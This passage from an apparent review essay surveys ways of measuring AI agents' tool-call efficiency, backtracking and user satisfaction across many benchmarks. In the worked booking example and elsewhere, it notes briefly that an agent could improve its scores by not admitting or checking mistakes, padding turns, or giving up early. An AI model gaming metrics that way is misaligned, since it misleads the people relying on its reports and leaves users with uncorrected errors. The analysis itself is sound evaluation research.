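| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
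| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 54.6% | 22.6 | 1.30 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18 | 22.3% | 92.7 | 12.58 million |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 strategy tasks, but Kimi made 2.4 times as many calls, and a smaller share of them produced new evidence. The two models may not have solved the same tasks, however. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest share of calls that produced new evidence among all 27 models, but it solved only 22 tasks, so its average may leave out some of the tasks that need the most exploration. The measure also ignores failed runs, which can use many tokens. Over the whole benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 44% of its tokens on the 15% of tasks that it failed.

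Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved avoids the first problem. On 158 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 15.2 calls and GPT-6.1 Terra 18.9, and Astra's EIR was 8 percentage points higher. On the 105 tasks that both Gemini models solved, Gemini-4-Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Gemini-3.8-Flash 36.0, and their EIRs differed by 29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also compared 22 pairs of models from the same family that differed clearly in accuracy. The more accurate model made fewer calls in 19 of the pairs and also had a higher EIR in 19.

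The labels can also show what kind of waste a better model avoids. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls on average than MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 102 tasks that both solved. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of the difference, and repeats and errors for 8%. In a similar comparison of Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent's Hunyuan, the shares were 84% and 1%. A simple program that looks for duplicate or failed calls would therefore miss most of the extra calls.

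For ranking models, though, the graphs add fairly little to a count of total calls. The two MiMo models made almost the same number of Effective calls on their shared tasks, about 15 each. If most agents need a similar number of productive calls, the EIR is roughly a constant divided by the total, so it ranks agents in much the same order as ranking them by fewest calls. The published results for all 27 models fit this, with a rank correlation between the two orders of about 0.95 on routine tasks and 0.83 on strategy tasks, where 1 would mean identical orders. The graphs seem most useful for diagnosing where an agent's extra calls go.

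### What the evidence graph misses

A finite graph can leave out useful work, which is then labeled Redundant. In one strategy task about the geometry of a shape shown in an image, Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate models of the shape, projected each one back onto the image, and chose the one that fit. It reached the correct answer in 35 calls, of which only 8 were labeled Effective. The older Kimi-K3 made 64 calls, 5 of them labeled Effective, and submitted a candidate that conflicted with its own earlier findings. At least some of the other 27 calls in the successful run were probably useful, since Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the problem by comparing candidates.

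All 27 models in the benchmark have a lower EIR on strategy tasks than on routine ones. The models may waste more calls when they aren't given a method, or the graphs may count less of their exploration as useful. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The scoring program also handles checks badly. It labels a call a Repeat based only on the tool and its arguments, even if something has changed since the earlier call. In the credit card example, it would give the careful agent's second look-up the same Repeat label as the other agent's pointless one. An agent that reruns a test command after fixing a bug would get that label too. If the agent checks with a different tool instead, the call is labeled Redundant unless the graph has a separate node for the check. So TAE-Bench, in its present form, doesn't solve the problem of telling useful calls from wasted ones.

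The paper describes a plan to check the labels against human judgment but reports no results from it. Two reviewers would label complete trajectories without seeing the automatic labels, paying attention to hard cases such as rereading a file after an update. The researchers would accept the program missing up to 10% of the calls that people consider useful. The team did replay a reference solution for each task and confirm that the graph matched its required calls, but this check covers only solutions the team already had. Until someone carries out the audit, an EIR of 34% is best understood as the share of calls that matched the graph, and the true share of useful calls is probably higher.

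### A high share of useful calls does not mean few calls

Even if every call were labeled correctly, an agent could have a higher rate of useful calls while making far more calls than necessary. Suppose two agents audit 32 receipts and each wastes four calls. One reads the receipts one at a time, so 32 of its 36 calls are useful and its rate is 89%. The other can view eight receipts at once, so it needs only four useful calls out of 8 in total, and its rate is 50%. The first agent scores higher despite making more than four times as many calls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a full score without making the fewest possible calls, and they report the rate and the number of calls together.

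One of the benchmark's real tasks is an audit of 32 receipts, and four models completed it correctly in very different ways:

| Model | Tool calls | Generation rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and read those, so it made far fewer calls than GPT-6.1 Terra, which ran text recognition on each receipt separately. But Terra needed fewer rounds than Sol because it sent all 32 requests in two rounds. DeepSeek made 1.7 times as many calls as Terra but needed more than six times as many rounds.

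The number of rounds predicts computing costs better than the number of calls, because the harness resends the conversation at each round. For the median model, rounds explained about 94% of the variation in token use between tasks (on a logarithmic scale), and calls explained 79%. Ranking agents by token use can therefore reverse their order. On routine tasks, Terra made more calls than GPT-6 Astra (18.6 against 14.7) and had a lower EIR (72% against 82%), but it used about a third fewer tokens. An operator that pays by the token might well prefer Terra, even though a larger share of its calls was unproductive.

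### The change in the chance of success

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define usefulness without listing the evidence in advance. The marginal tool utility of a call is the change it makes to the probability that the agent solves the task:

Δᵢ = P(success | calls 1 to i) − P(success | calls 1 to i − 1)

Tool efficiency is the share of calls for which Δ is above zero. That condition is close to what people usually mean by a useful call, and calls can meet it on any route that works.

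The probabilities are hard to estimate. One could run the agent many times from just before a call and many times from just after it, then compare the success rates, but doing this for every call would take a lot of compute. Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 read the trajectory before and after each call and decide only whether the chance of success had clearly gone up. The judge saw the result of the call but not how the attempt ended, so the outcome couldn't affect its judgment.

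The researchers tested the idea on 25 tasks in which an agent repairs faulty software. The full tool set gave the agent three services: system logs, chat messages between developers, and a tracker for tickets and specifications. They compared this set with one that had only the logs and one that had none of the three services. They expected the logs to be useful and the other two services to be distractions. Tool efficiency here covers only calls to these services, not the agent's file searches or code edits.

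| Services available | Passes, GPT-5.3-Codex | Passes, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool efficiency, GPT-5.3-Codex | Tool efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.359 | 0.367 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.720 | 0.593 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 | undefined | undefined |

The judge's labels matched the expectation. With the full set, it labeled 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 log queries useful, compared with 7 of 49 chat queries and 23 of 76 ticket queries. Neither model lost any passes when chat and tickets were removed, but they lost three and four when the logs were removed as well.

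These are small numbers. Even if all four tasks in Gemini's gap changed in the same direction, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Iskandar and Gamez report consistent results across two runs, which helps a little, but 25 tasks of a single kind can't establish much. The test also checks the labels only as a group, so it can show that chat was of little use overall, but not that the judge correctly identified the seven chat queries that supposedly helped.

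Efficiency probably rose from 0.359 to 0.720 because the mostly useless chat and ticket queries were no longer in the denominator, not because the agents made better use of their tools. They queried the logs about as well as before. About 66% of GPT-5.3-Codex's log queries were useful with the full set of tools, and 67% were with logs only. For Gemini, the share went from 55% to 53%.

Reducing utility to a plus or minus sign also loses information. Iskandar and Gamez consider a tool useful if more of its calls have positive utility than not, and they treat this as equivalent to a positive total. But suppose one log query raises the chance of success from 10% to 80%, and three others change nothing. The total utility is +0.7, but the tool would count as useless because only one of its four calls is useful. Removing it would make the agent much worse.

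The definition can also count a call as wasted when it was worth making but found nothing. One of the judge's common reasons for denying credit was that a valid query had returned an empty result. Similarly, if an agent checks every update and one in ten contains a mistake, nine out of ten checks will not change the chance of success, even though checking every update is worthwhile. Iskandar and Gamez did not compare any of the judge's labels with human ones, and they leave the study of calls that change files or records to future work.

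*TACO* (2026), a training method, estimates the same kind of difference from the agent's own answers, by comparing whether the answer was right just before a tool call with whether it was right afterwards. The difference is positive only if a wrong answer became right, so a call that confirms a right answer gets zero. The difference also includes the effect of any reasoning the model did after seeing the result, so it measures the decision to call the tool more than the information that came back.

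A stricter test is whether the agent needed the tool at all. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined two agents that answer questions about images by writing and running code. When asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, an agent wrote code that only reloaded the photograph, then answered. The researchers reran both agents with an instruction not to use code and trained a separate model without tools. At least one of these tool-free versions solved 93% of the problems that one agent had solved with tools, and 96% of those the other had solved. Even where the tool seemed to contribute to the answer, the same agent also solved most of the problems without it.

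Using tools hurt the agent DeepEyesV2 about as often as it helped. Among the problems on which it used a tool, 9.3% went from wrong to right compared with its tool-free run, and 9.4% went from right to wrong. So a call can look productive in the trajectory and still make no difference to what the agent can do. This probably applies less to customer service, because a model can often answer a question about a picture without a tool but needs one to look up a customer's balance.

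*AdaVDR* (2026) applies a similar test to single calls in research on videos. A call counts as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model cannot recover without the call. By this standard, only about 54% of the calls were necessary before the researchers trained the agent to be more selective.

### Language models as judges of efficiency

An evaluator can also ask a language model which calls were wasteful, without using the graph or the probabilities. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, gave a language-model judge the final answer and a list of everything the tools had returned. The judge picked the smallest set of results from which the answer followed, and every other result counted as unnecessary. This method judges calls entirely in hindsight, so a search that rules out a plausible alternative counts as unnecessary, as does any check that confirms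 the answer.

Kim and colleagues inserted pointless steps into trajectories and tested the judge on them. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94.6% of steps correctly with the list of tool results and 86.1% without it. On another dataset, the list made almost no difference for the same model. The correct labels are reliable because the researchers added the waste themselves. But a pointless step added to a clean solution is probably easier to spot than the doubtful cases in a real attempt, and the test didn't include a sensible search that found nothing.

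*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tried to make the judge fairer to such attempts. Its benchmark has 2,620 conversations, each with a vague opening request from a simulated user and two follow-ups. After each conversation, a language model estimates the fewest calls the task needed and sorts the agent's calls into four categories. Efficient calls add new information along a minimal path. Redundant calls repeat earlier work, add nothing, or could have been avoided with better planning. Justified attempts were well motivated but returned an error or nothing useful. Justified retries repeat a call for a good reason, such as an earlier failure or information that changes in real time.

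The judge then gives an efficiency score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. One or two slightly redundant calls lower the score to 0.75, and several lower it to 0.5. The judge is told to assess a call by its arguments and by what the agent knew at the time, and to ignore what the call returned. This is the right way to treat the second balance look-up, and the clearest attempt in any of these methods to separate a bad decision from bad luck. The execution is less careful, because the judge sees the whole conversation, including the final answer, and must assign every call to a category even though its form has no field for justified attempts.

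The efficiency score does not require the agent to complete the task, and an agent that never uses a tool gets 1.0 even if it should have used one. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Efficiency score | Tool calls per conversation | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.696 | 3.6 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 7.2 | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.573 | 8.3 | 64.5% |
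| Gemma 4 31B | 0.529 | 10.6 | 67.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.439 | 17.4 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.433 | 15.6 | 57.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the best efficiency score and the second-worst success rate. It handled 28% of initial requests without calling an outside service, and resolved only 44% of those. GLM-5.2 has the second-best success rate and the second-worst efficiency score.

Gholami and colleagues combine efficiency with four other ratings (consistency, relevance, correctness and adaptability) into an overall quality score. The models' ranking by this score has a correlation of only 0.23 with their ranking by success. For the efficiency score alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.15. There are so few models that leaving out just one, GPT-5.4-mini, raises the correlation to about 0.5.

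In one conversation, the agent that gives up gets the higher efficiency score. A user asks about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool returns a list of brands that stops before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini requests the same list again and gives up, then does much the same on both follow-ups. It gets 0.75 for efficiency and 0.925 overall, though it resolves none of the three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 tries several brand numbers, finds nothing reliable, tells the user so, and describes the phone from its own knowledge. It gets 0.50 for efficiency and 0.60 overall, though the separate judge of task success passes it on all three requests.

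The four categories also change the ranking of models very little. Across the nine models, the rankings by efficiency score and by fewest tool calls have a correlation of 0.97, even higher than in TAE-Bench. The judge may well make useful distinctions within a conversation, but averaged over thousands of conversations, its score adds little to what a call count shows about a model.

Of these methods, *ToolTurns* has the most direct comparison with human opinion. It reports agreement between its judge and human raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.68 on whether the agent had resolved a request and 0.53 on the five quality ratings together. The paper doesn't say how many conversations people rated. It also gives no separate figure for efficiency, one of the five ratings, so agreement on efficiency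 could be good or poor. People may also disagree with one another about whether an extra call was worthwhile, which would limit how closely any judge could match them.

Information a judge receives before it starts may also bias its score. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two language-model judges used their own tools to inspect the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One of them had first received a false warning from a supposed expert. It deferred to the warning and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. The judges were scoring success, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for efficiency. But a judge shown that an attempt failed could plausibly score the searches that led there more harshly, even if they were reasonable at the time. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same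 calls with different endings.

Human labels for individual steps would help as well. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has people mark which subgoal each step of a computer-use agent serves and whether the step makes progress toward it, then compares a language model's labels with theirs. But a check may be worthwhile even if it makes no progress. To test efficiency judges, people would also need to label whether each call was worth making, given what the agent knew at the time.

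## How can conversational backtracking be counted?

Backtracking, which τ-Knowledge names but doesn't measure, is hard to count partly because the term covers several kinds of event:

- The agent asks again for something the user has already provided.
- The agent retracts or corrects something it said.
- The agent undoes an action and does it differently.
- The user has to correct the agent.
- The user changes their mind.

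One mistake can cause several backtracking events. Suppose an agent closes the wrong card. The user objects, and the agent apologizes and reopens the card. Counting each event would penalize the agent three times for one mistake, so it makes more sense to count the whole episode once.

A user's change of mind shouldn't count against the agent, because no agent can act on a wish the user hasn't formed yet. Penalizing reversals like the one in τ-Knowledge's lost-wallet conversation would lower the scores of agents that happen to serve indecisive users. The exception is a change of mind that the agent caused, for example by mentioning a cancellation fee only after making the booking.

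### Who notices a problem and who fixes it

In 1977, the sociologists Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks worked on a similar classification in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, using recordings of everyday talk. They preferred "repair" to "correction" because speakers often go back over something that contained no audible error, such as when they search for a name, and often leave real errors uncorrected. They called whatever the repair addresses the "trouble source".

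Their most useful distinction for scoring agents is between starting a repair and completing it. The speaker who produced the trouble source can do either step, and so can the other speaker, which gives four combinations. The table shows these combinations for an agent that gets a card's annual fee wrong.

| | Agent fixes it | User fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent notices | The agent says the fee is $95, then corrects this to $75. | The agent says its figure looks wrong, and the user supplies the right one. |
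| User notices | The user asks whether $95 is right, and the agent looks it up again. | The user tells the agent that the fee is $75. |

A repair can also fail, whoever started it.

Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers usually noticed and fixed problems in their own speech within the same turn. Repairs started by the listener mostly took several turns, partly because listeners tended to point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they knew the answer. An evaluator should therefore record mistakes that the user had to notice separately from those the agent caught on its own, since they probably take more effort from the user.

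The pattern may not carry over entirely to text. A chat agent composes its whole message before sending it, so it can fix a mistake in its reasoning without the user seeing it. The scheme also counts repairs regardless of who is at fault. When an agent asks a vague customer which card they mean, the question counts as a repair, with the customer's message as the trouble source. To score agents, a coder also has to record whose message caused the trouble and whether the agent already had the information it needed.

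### Loops and returns in an agent's actions

Programs can detect some backtracking in an agent's actions without interpreting the conversation. *TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for agents, defines a cycle as a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, with no smaller cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one immediately before it. The measure is then

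Loop Ratio = actions in loops / all actions

Suppose an agent opens a settings menu and closes it, which is a cycle of two actions. If it immediately repeats the cycle, the second pair of actions is a loop. In an attempt with 10 actions, the Loop Ratio is 20%. The first visit doesn't count, which is reasonable because the agent may have learned from it that the menu was a dead end.

This definition handles the balance look-ups from the previous section better than TAE-Bench does. It counts looking up a balance twice in a row as a loop, but not looking it up before and after a payment, because the payment changed the account.

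*TIDE* covers 17 models and five environments, including Sudoku, simulated shopping and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its actions in FrozenLake on loops, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in every environment. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but in its FrozenLake results the share of actions spent on loops rose from 32.0% to 37.7% between the smaller and larger Qwen3 instruct models, and from 5.4% to 9.5% between two Llama models.

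Since strong models from 2025 already had ratios close to zero, the measure probably can't distinguish between current agents. It also misses most conversational backtracking. For example, it misses an agent that asks for a date of birth in its second turn and again in its sixth, because the repeats aren't consecutive, and one that freezes and then unfreezes a card, because that is a cycle rather than a loop.

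A broader method counts every return to an earlier action, whatever happened in between. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted 4,000 coding-agent trajectories into graphs. Each distinct action is a node, so repeating an action creates a path back to the same node. Their program counts these returns and how many actions each one took.

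The program also sorts actions into three phases: finding the bug, editing the code and testing the edit. A move to an earlier phase is a "strategic backtrack". The program treats a backtrack as wasteful if the last action before it failed, and attributes it to poor reasoning or tool use. If that action succeeded, the backtrack counts as normal work. A customer-service benchmark could borrow this rule by checking whether the agent went back because its previous step had gone wrong.

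One weakness of the rule is that an agent can avoid backtracking by not checking its work. In one trajectory, an agent edited the code, ran a test, found that the bug was still there and went back to editing. The program flagged this return to editing as backtracking. If the agent had submitted the first edit untested, it would not have backtracked.

The results also suggest that not every return is waste. Failed attempts generally contained more returns than successful ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 solved more problems than the other models while showing a greater number of inefficient patterns in its search for bugs. When the researchers manually reviewed a sample of suspicious patterns, they judged none of those in the testing phase to be inefficient.

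Some loops are plainly useless, though. One agent attempted the same kind of failing edit 183 times, until it ran out of budget. The researchers built a monitor that warns an agent when it starts to loop or skips a phase, and sometimes cancels its last step. On 86 tasks in which these problems kept recurring, the monitor reduced looping by more than 90%, and the average attempt with DeepSeek-V3 went from 41.4 steps to 28.3. The number of solved tasks rose from about 9 to about 19, but this comparison favors the monitor because, without it, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all of its repeated runs.

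### Counting users' corrections

Another approach is to count how often users object. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. A language model labelled each user message as a correction, a rejection, a report of failure or none of these. Users objected in one of these three ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

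The same study rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so it would be wrong to conclude that the agents failed half the time. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Baumann and colleagues label "mind changers" separately, but they apply the label to whole sessions, so it doesn't identify which messages were changes of mind.

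The rate also depends on the method. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched for words that signal a correction and found them in 38.7% of sessions with several user messages. This figure can't be compared with SWE-chat's, because it is a share of sessions instead of turns, and a word list misses corrections phrased in other ways. About 7,000 of the 12,000 corrections that the paper sorts by cause concerned lost context, meaning that the agent had lost track of something from earlier. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 people named lost context as a problem, more than named any other. Re-asking may deserve its own count because it is a natural symptom of lost context.

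*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, uses a more careful rule to label messages. A message is not pushback if it answers the agent's question, gives the next step after the agent has finished a piece of work, or adds information that the agent could not have had. This excludes many changes of mind. A question can count as pushback if it casts doubt on something the agent did.

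Even a correctly labelled objection doesn't prove the agent was wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how people react when an assistant disagrees with them and when it agrees. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
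| Disagrees, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant correctly disagreed with them than when it wrongly agreed. The simulated users, all played by one model, mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, sometimes even when it had agreed with the view they were supposed to hold. A benchmark with simulated users could therefore record far more corrections than real users would make in response to the same mistakes.

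### Answering before the details arrive

Models backtrack partly because they commit to an answer before they know enough. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving word problems. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long until the boy is ready, then reveals at most one further detail per turn.

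The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower when the details arrived gradually. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from lower reliability. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs of the same task more than doubled.

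On the code and maths tasks, models that first proposed an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9 points, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may answer early for reasons that also make them fail. A second experiment gives better evidence that earlier messages lower scores. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the user gave all the details in one list, 59.1 when the user gave them gradually, and 76.6 when the user gave them gradually and then restated them all at the end. That final message contained the same details as the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points presumably came from the earlier messages.

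Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to hold off answering while details were missing, and also trained them on the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score on tasks where details were given gradually rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

Newer models still have the problem, though it may be shrinking. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. The retest did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

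Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are noise, because repeated runs often differed. Still, replacing the replies helped when the model had to write tool calls and hurt when it had to write code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

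Counting backtracking can miss these failures. A model that sticks to its wrong assumption never retracts anything, and the simulated user in this experiment only supplies details and doesn't complain, so a conversation could have a backtracking count of zero and still end in a wrong answer. A low count is therefore a good sign only in attempts that pass a success gate.

### A labelled booking

Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel room for two in Lyon for the weekend, at no more than €150 a night. The table labels each of the agent's turns. The last column shows who noticed the problem and who fixed it.

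| Turn | What happens | Label | Noticed / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks whether the guests want one bed or two. | Needed clarification | Agent / user |
| 2 | The user wants two. The agent offers a room for €130. | Progress | |
| 3 | The user accepts. The agent asks how many people are staying. | Agent-caused backtracking | Agent / user |
| 4 | The user repeats that there are two. The agent books Saturday night. | Progress | |
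| 5 | The user asks what happened to Friday. The agent cancels the booking and makes a new one for both nights. | Agent-caused backtracking | User / agent |
| 6 | The user's friend can't come, so the user picks the following weekend. The agent moves the booking. | User-caused revision | |
| 7 | The user asks about breakfast. The agent says it is included. | Progress | |
| 8 | The user says thanks. The agent corrects itself: breakfast costs €12. It offers to add it. | Agent-caused backtracking | Agent / agent |
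| 9 | The user agrees. The agent adds breakfast and confirms. | Progress | |

The backtracking rate is the number of agent-caused backtracking turns divided by the agent's total turns, which here is 3/9, or 33%. Also counting the change of weekend would raise the rate to 44%, even though the agent handled that request correctly.

Turns 1 and 3 have the same entry in the last column because in both the agent asked and the user answered, but in turn 3 the agent asked for the number of guests, which the user had already given. Turns 4 and 7 count as progress even though each contains a mistake, because the mistake is counted when the agent goes back to correct it. If the agent had never admitted the breakfast mistake, turns 8 and 9 would disappear and the rate would fall to 2/7, or 29%, but the user would face an unexpected bill. The agent could also lower its rate to 3/12, or 25%, by adding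 three turns of small talk, so the count of three backtracking turns should appear next to the rate.

Two careful coders could disagree about turn 5. One might argue that "the weekend" usually includes Friday night, or that the agent should have asked before booking. The other might call it a user-caused revision, because the request was vague and the user only clarified it afterwards. The rule in *SWE-WhatIf* doesn't settle this, because the agent didn't have the information but could have got it with one question. Coders could also disagree about turn 3 if the agent had read back "two guests" for confirmation just before taking payment.

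If the coders differ only on turn 5, they agree on eight of nine turns, or 89%, but one reports a backtracking rate of 33% and the other 22%. Because backtracking turns are a minority, coders can agree on most turns and still report very different rates. A benchmark should therefore publish the coders' agreement on the backtracking label separately.

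## How much do people mind an extra turn or tool call?

In the invented task, run A takes four turns too many and run B makes eight tool calls too many. To put both on one scale, an evaluator has to decide how many extra calls are as bad as one extra turn. Researchers have tried to estimate this ratio from people's judgments in two ways. Some ask users how satisfied they were and work out which features of the conversation predict their answers. Others show annotators two successful attempts at the same task and ask which was more efficient.

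### Predicting users' satisfaction

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues started from a comparison of two telephone systems for train times. One checked every detail with the caller ("Do you want to leave from Torino?"), while the other assumed it had heard correctly and left the caller to object. The careful system succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed this formula:

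Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, measured as the share of details that the caller and the system communicated correctly, adjusted for chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as elapsed time, the number of turns or the number of repairs. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

Callers complete assigned tasks and fill in a satisfaction survey after each one. A linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their survey scores. With these weights, an evaluator can estimate satisfaction from the logs of later conversations without surveying anyone.

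The paper illustrates this with invented data for 16 callers. Task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get −0.78, so the system that didn't check every detail scores higher. The formula leaves out the number of utterances, partly because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. These data aren't evidence about real callers, but the same problem can arise with real data. If long conversations are nearly always the ones with many repairs, you can't use a regression to determine whether people dislike the length or the repairs.

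### Weights from real callers

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), had 20 people each complete four tasks with TOOT, another train-timetable system. They scored satisfaction by adding up the answers to eight questions, including ones about the pace of the conversation and whether the person would use the system regularly.

*DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) reports a much larger test, covering nine travel-booking systems and 1,904 calls. In 2000, recruited callers tried every system within a few days. In 2001, frequent travellers each used one system over six months, partly to plan real trips.

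Hajdinjak and Mihelič tested two versions of a weather service in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006). They suspected that speech-recognition errors annoyed callers enough to hide the effect of everything else, so they had a hidden person listen to the callers in place of the speech recognizer.

| Test | Largest weights | Weight of time | Variation in satisfaction explained |
|---|---|---|---|
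| TOOT | Speech recognition 0.45, task success 0.33 | −0.14 | 55% |
| Travel booking, 2000 | Task completion 0.43, speech recognition 0.21 | −0.15 | 38% |
| Travel booking, 2001 | Time −0.44, words per system turn 0.41 | −0.44 | 27% |
| Weather, version 1 | Replies that no data were available −0.69 | not in the formula | 58% |
| Weather, version 2 | Share of checking moves −0.30, time −0.23 | −0.23 | 26% |

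A weight of −0.14 means that when a conversation took one standard deviation longer, satisfaction was 0.14 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. Litman and Pan's result led them to question the common assumption that efficiency is central to a system's performance. In the 2001 travel test, however, time had the largest weight of all. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues suggest this was because the systems had got better at completing the task, so callers had less reason to be unhappy about failure. If so, efficiency should also matter more to users of AI agents as success rates rise. But the callers and tasks also changed between the two years, so the comparison is weak evidence for this.

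None of these formulas includes the number of turns, although both the TOOT and travel studies recorded it. Turns and time probably rose together, so including turns as well would have added little. The weights also depend on how much each factor varied in the test. If all the systems had taken about the same time, time would have had a small weight even if callers hated waiting. This makes it hard to derive a penalty per turn from any of these results.

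It is also unclear how well the weights carry over to other systems. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, reported that such formulas generalized well across two systems and different groups of users. But Hajdinjak and Mihelič found that none of the predictors in the formula for their first version reappeared in the formula for the second, although the service and the survey were the same. They also doubted that it makes sense to add up eight survey answers that may measure different things.

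### The same method with a language model

The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* says researchers now use PARADISE much less because newer chatbots are too complex for it. But *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, August 2026) applied it to programmers using GitHub's Copilot assistant. The programmers had to judge whether a medical-records program met privacy requirements, such as having procedures for creating passwords.

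Three predictors remained (standardized weights in parentheses). Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were long (−0.583) and when it gave information in more turns (−0.485), and higher when it took the initiative (0.422). A turn here is one exchange between the programmer and the assistant. The number of turns in which the assistant gave information is almost a count of all turns, since the two had a correlation of 0.98. Its weight, converted to the original units with the published standard deviations, is a drop of roughly a quarter of a point per extra turn, on a survey where scores ranged from 20 to 37.

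This is the closest estimate in the PARADISE studies of how much people mind each extra turn, but it isn't very reliable. The researchers started with 21 possible predictors and only 32 conversations, so some of the predictors they kept may be there by chance. Harder requirements could also have caused both longer conversations and lower satisfaction.

Task success did not predict satisfaction. The programmers mostly agreed with the assistant's answers, even though those answers matched the experts' poorly, with an F1 score of 0.38 on whether a requirement was met. In one case, the assistant cited code for resetting a password as evidence about creating one, and the programmer strongly agreed. Users can't mark down errors they don't notice, so a satisfaction survey can't replace an independent success gate.

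### The RideWay benchmark

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing only successful attempts at the same task. The benchmark, from researchers at the ride-hailing company Didi, has 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese. The agent has 26 tools for things like searching for places, estimating journey times, and booking or cancelling rides. In many tasks, the agent isn't told a requirement at first, or the passenger changes plans midway and expects earlier preferences to still apply.

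The researchers ran 24 models three times on each task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. Three other language models judged success, and an attempt passed if at least two approved it. A human annotator who hadn't seen the verdicts agreed with 90.7% of them on a random sample of 75 attempts.

Human annotators set the reference effort by doing each task, talking to the simulated passenger and using the same tools as the agent, so the reference allows for the questions an agent has to ask. It is their median number of tool calls and turns, which averages 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns across tasks. The annotators mostly agreed on how much effort a task took. The gap between their highest and lowest counts averaged about two calls and two turns.

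The score, called Efficiency Utility, is

U = success × λ_tool^(excess calls) × λ_turn^(excess turns)

As in Success weighted by Path Length, a failed attempt scores 0. A successful attempt scores 1 if it stays within the reference numbers of calls and turns. Each call or turn above its reference multiplies the score by the corresponding λ, a number below 1.

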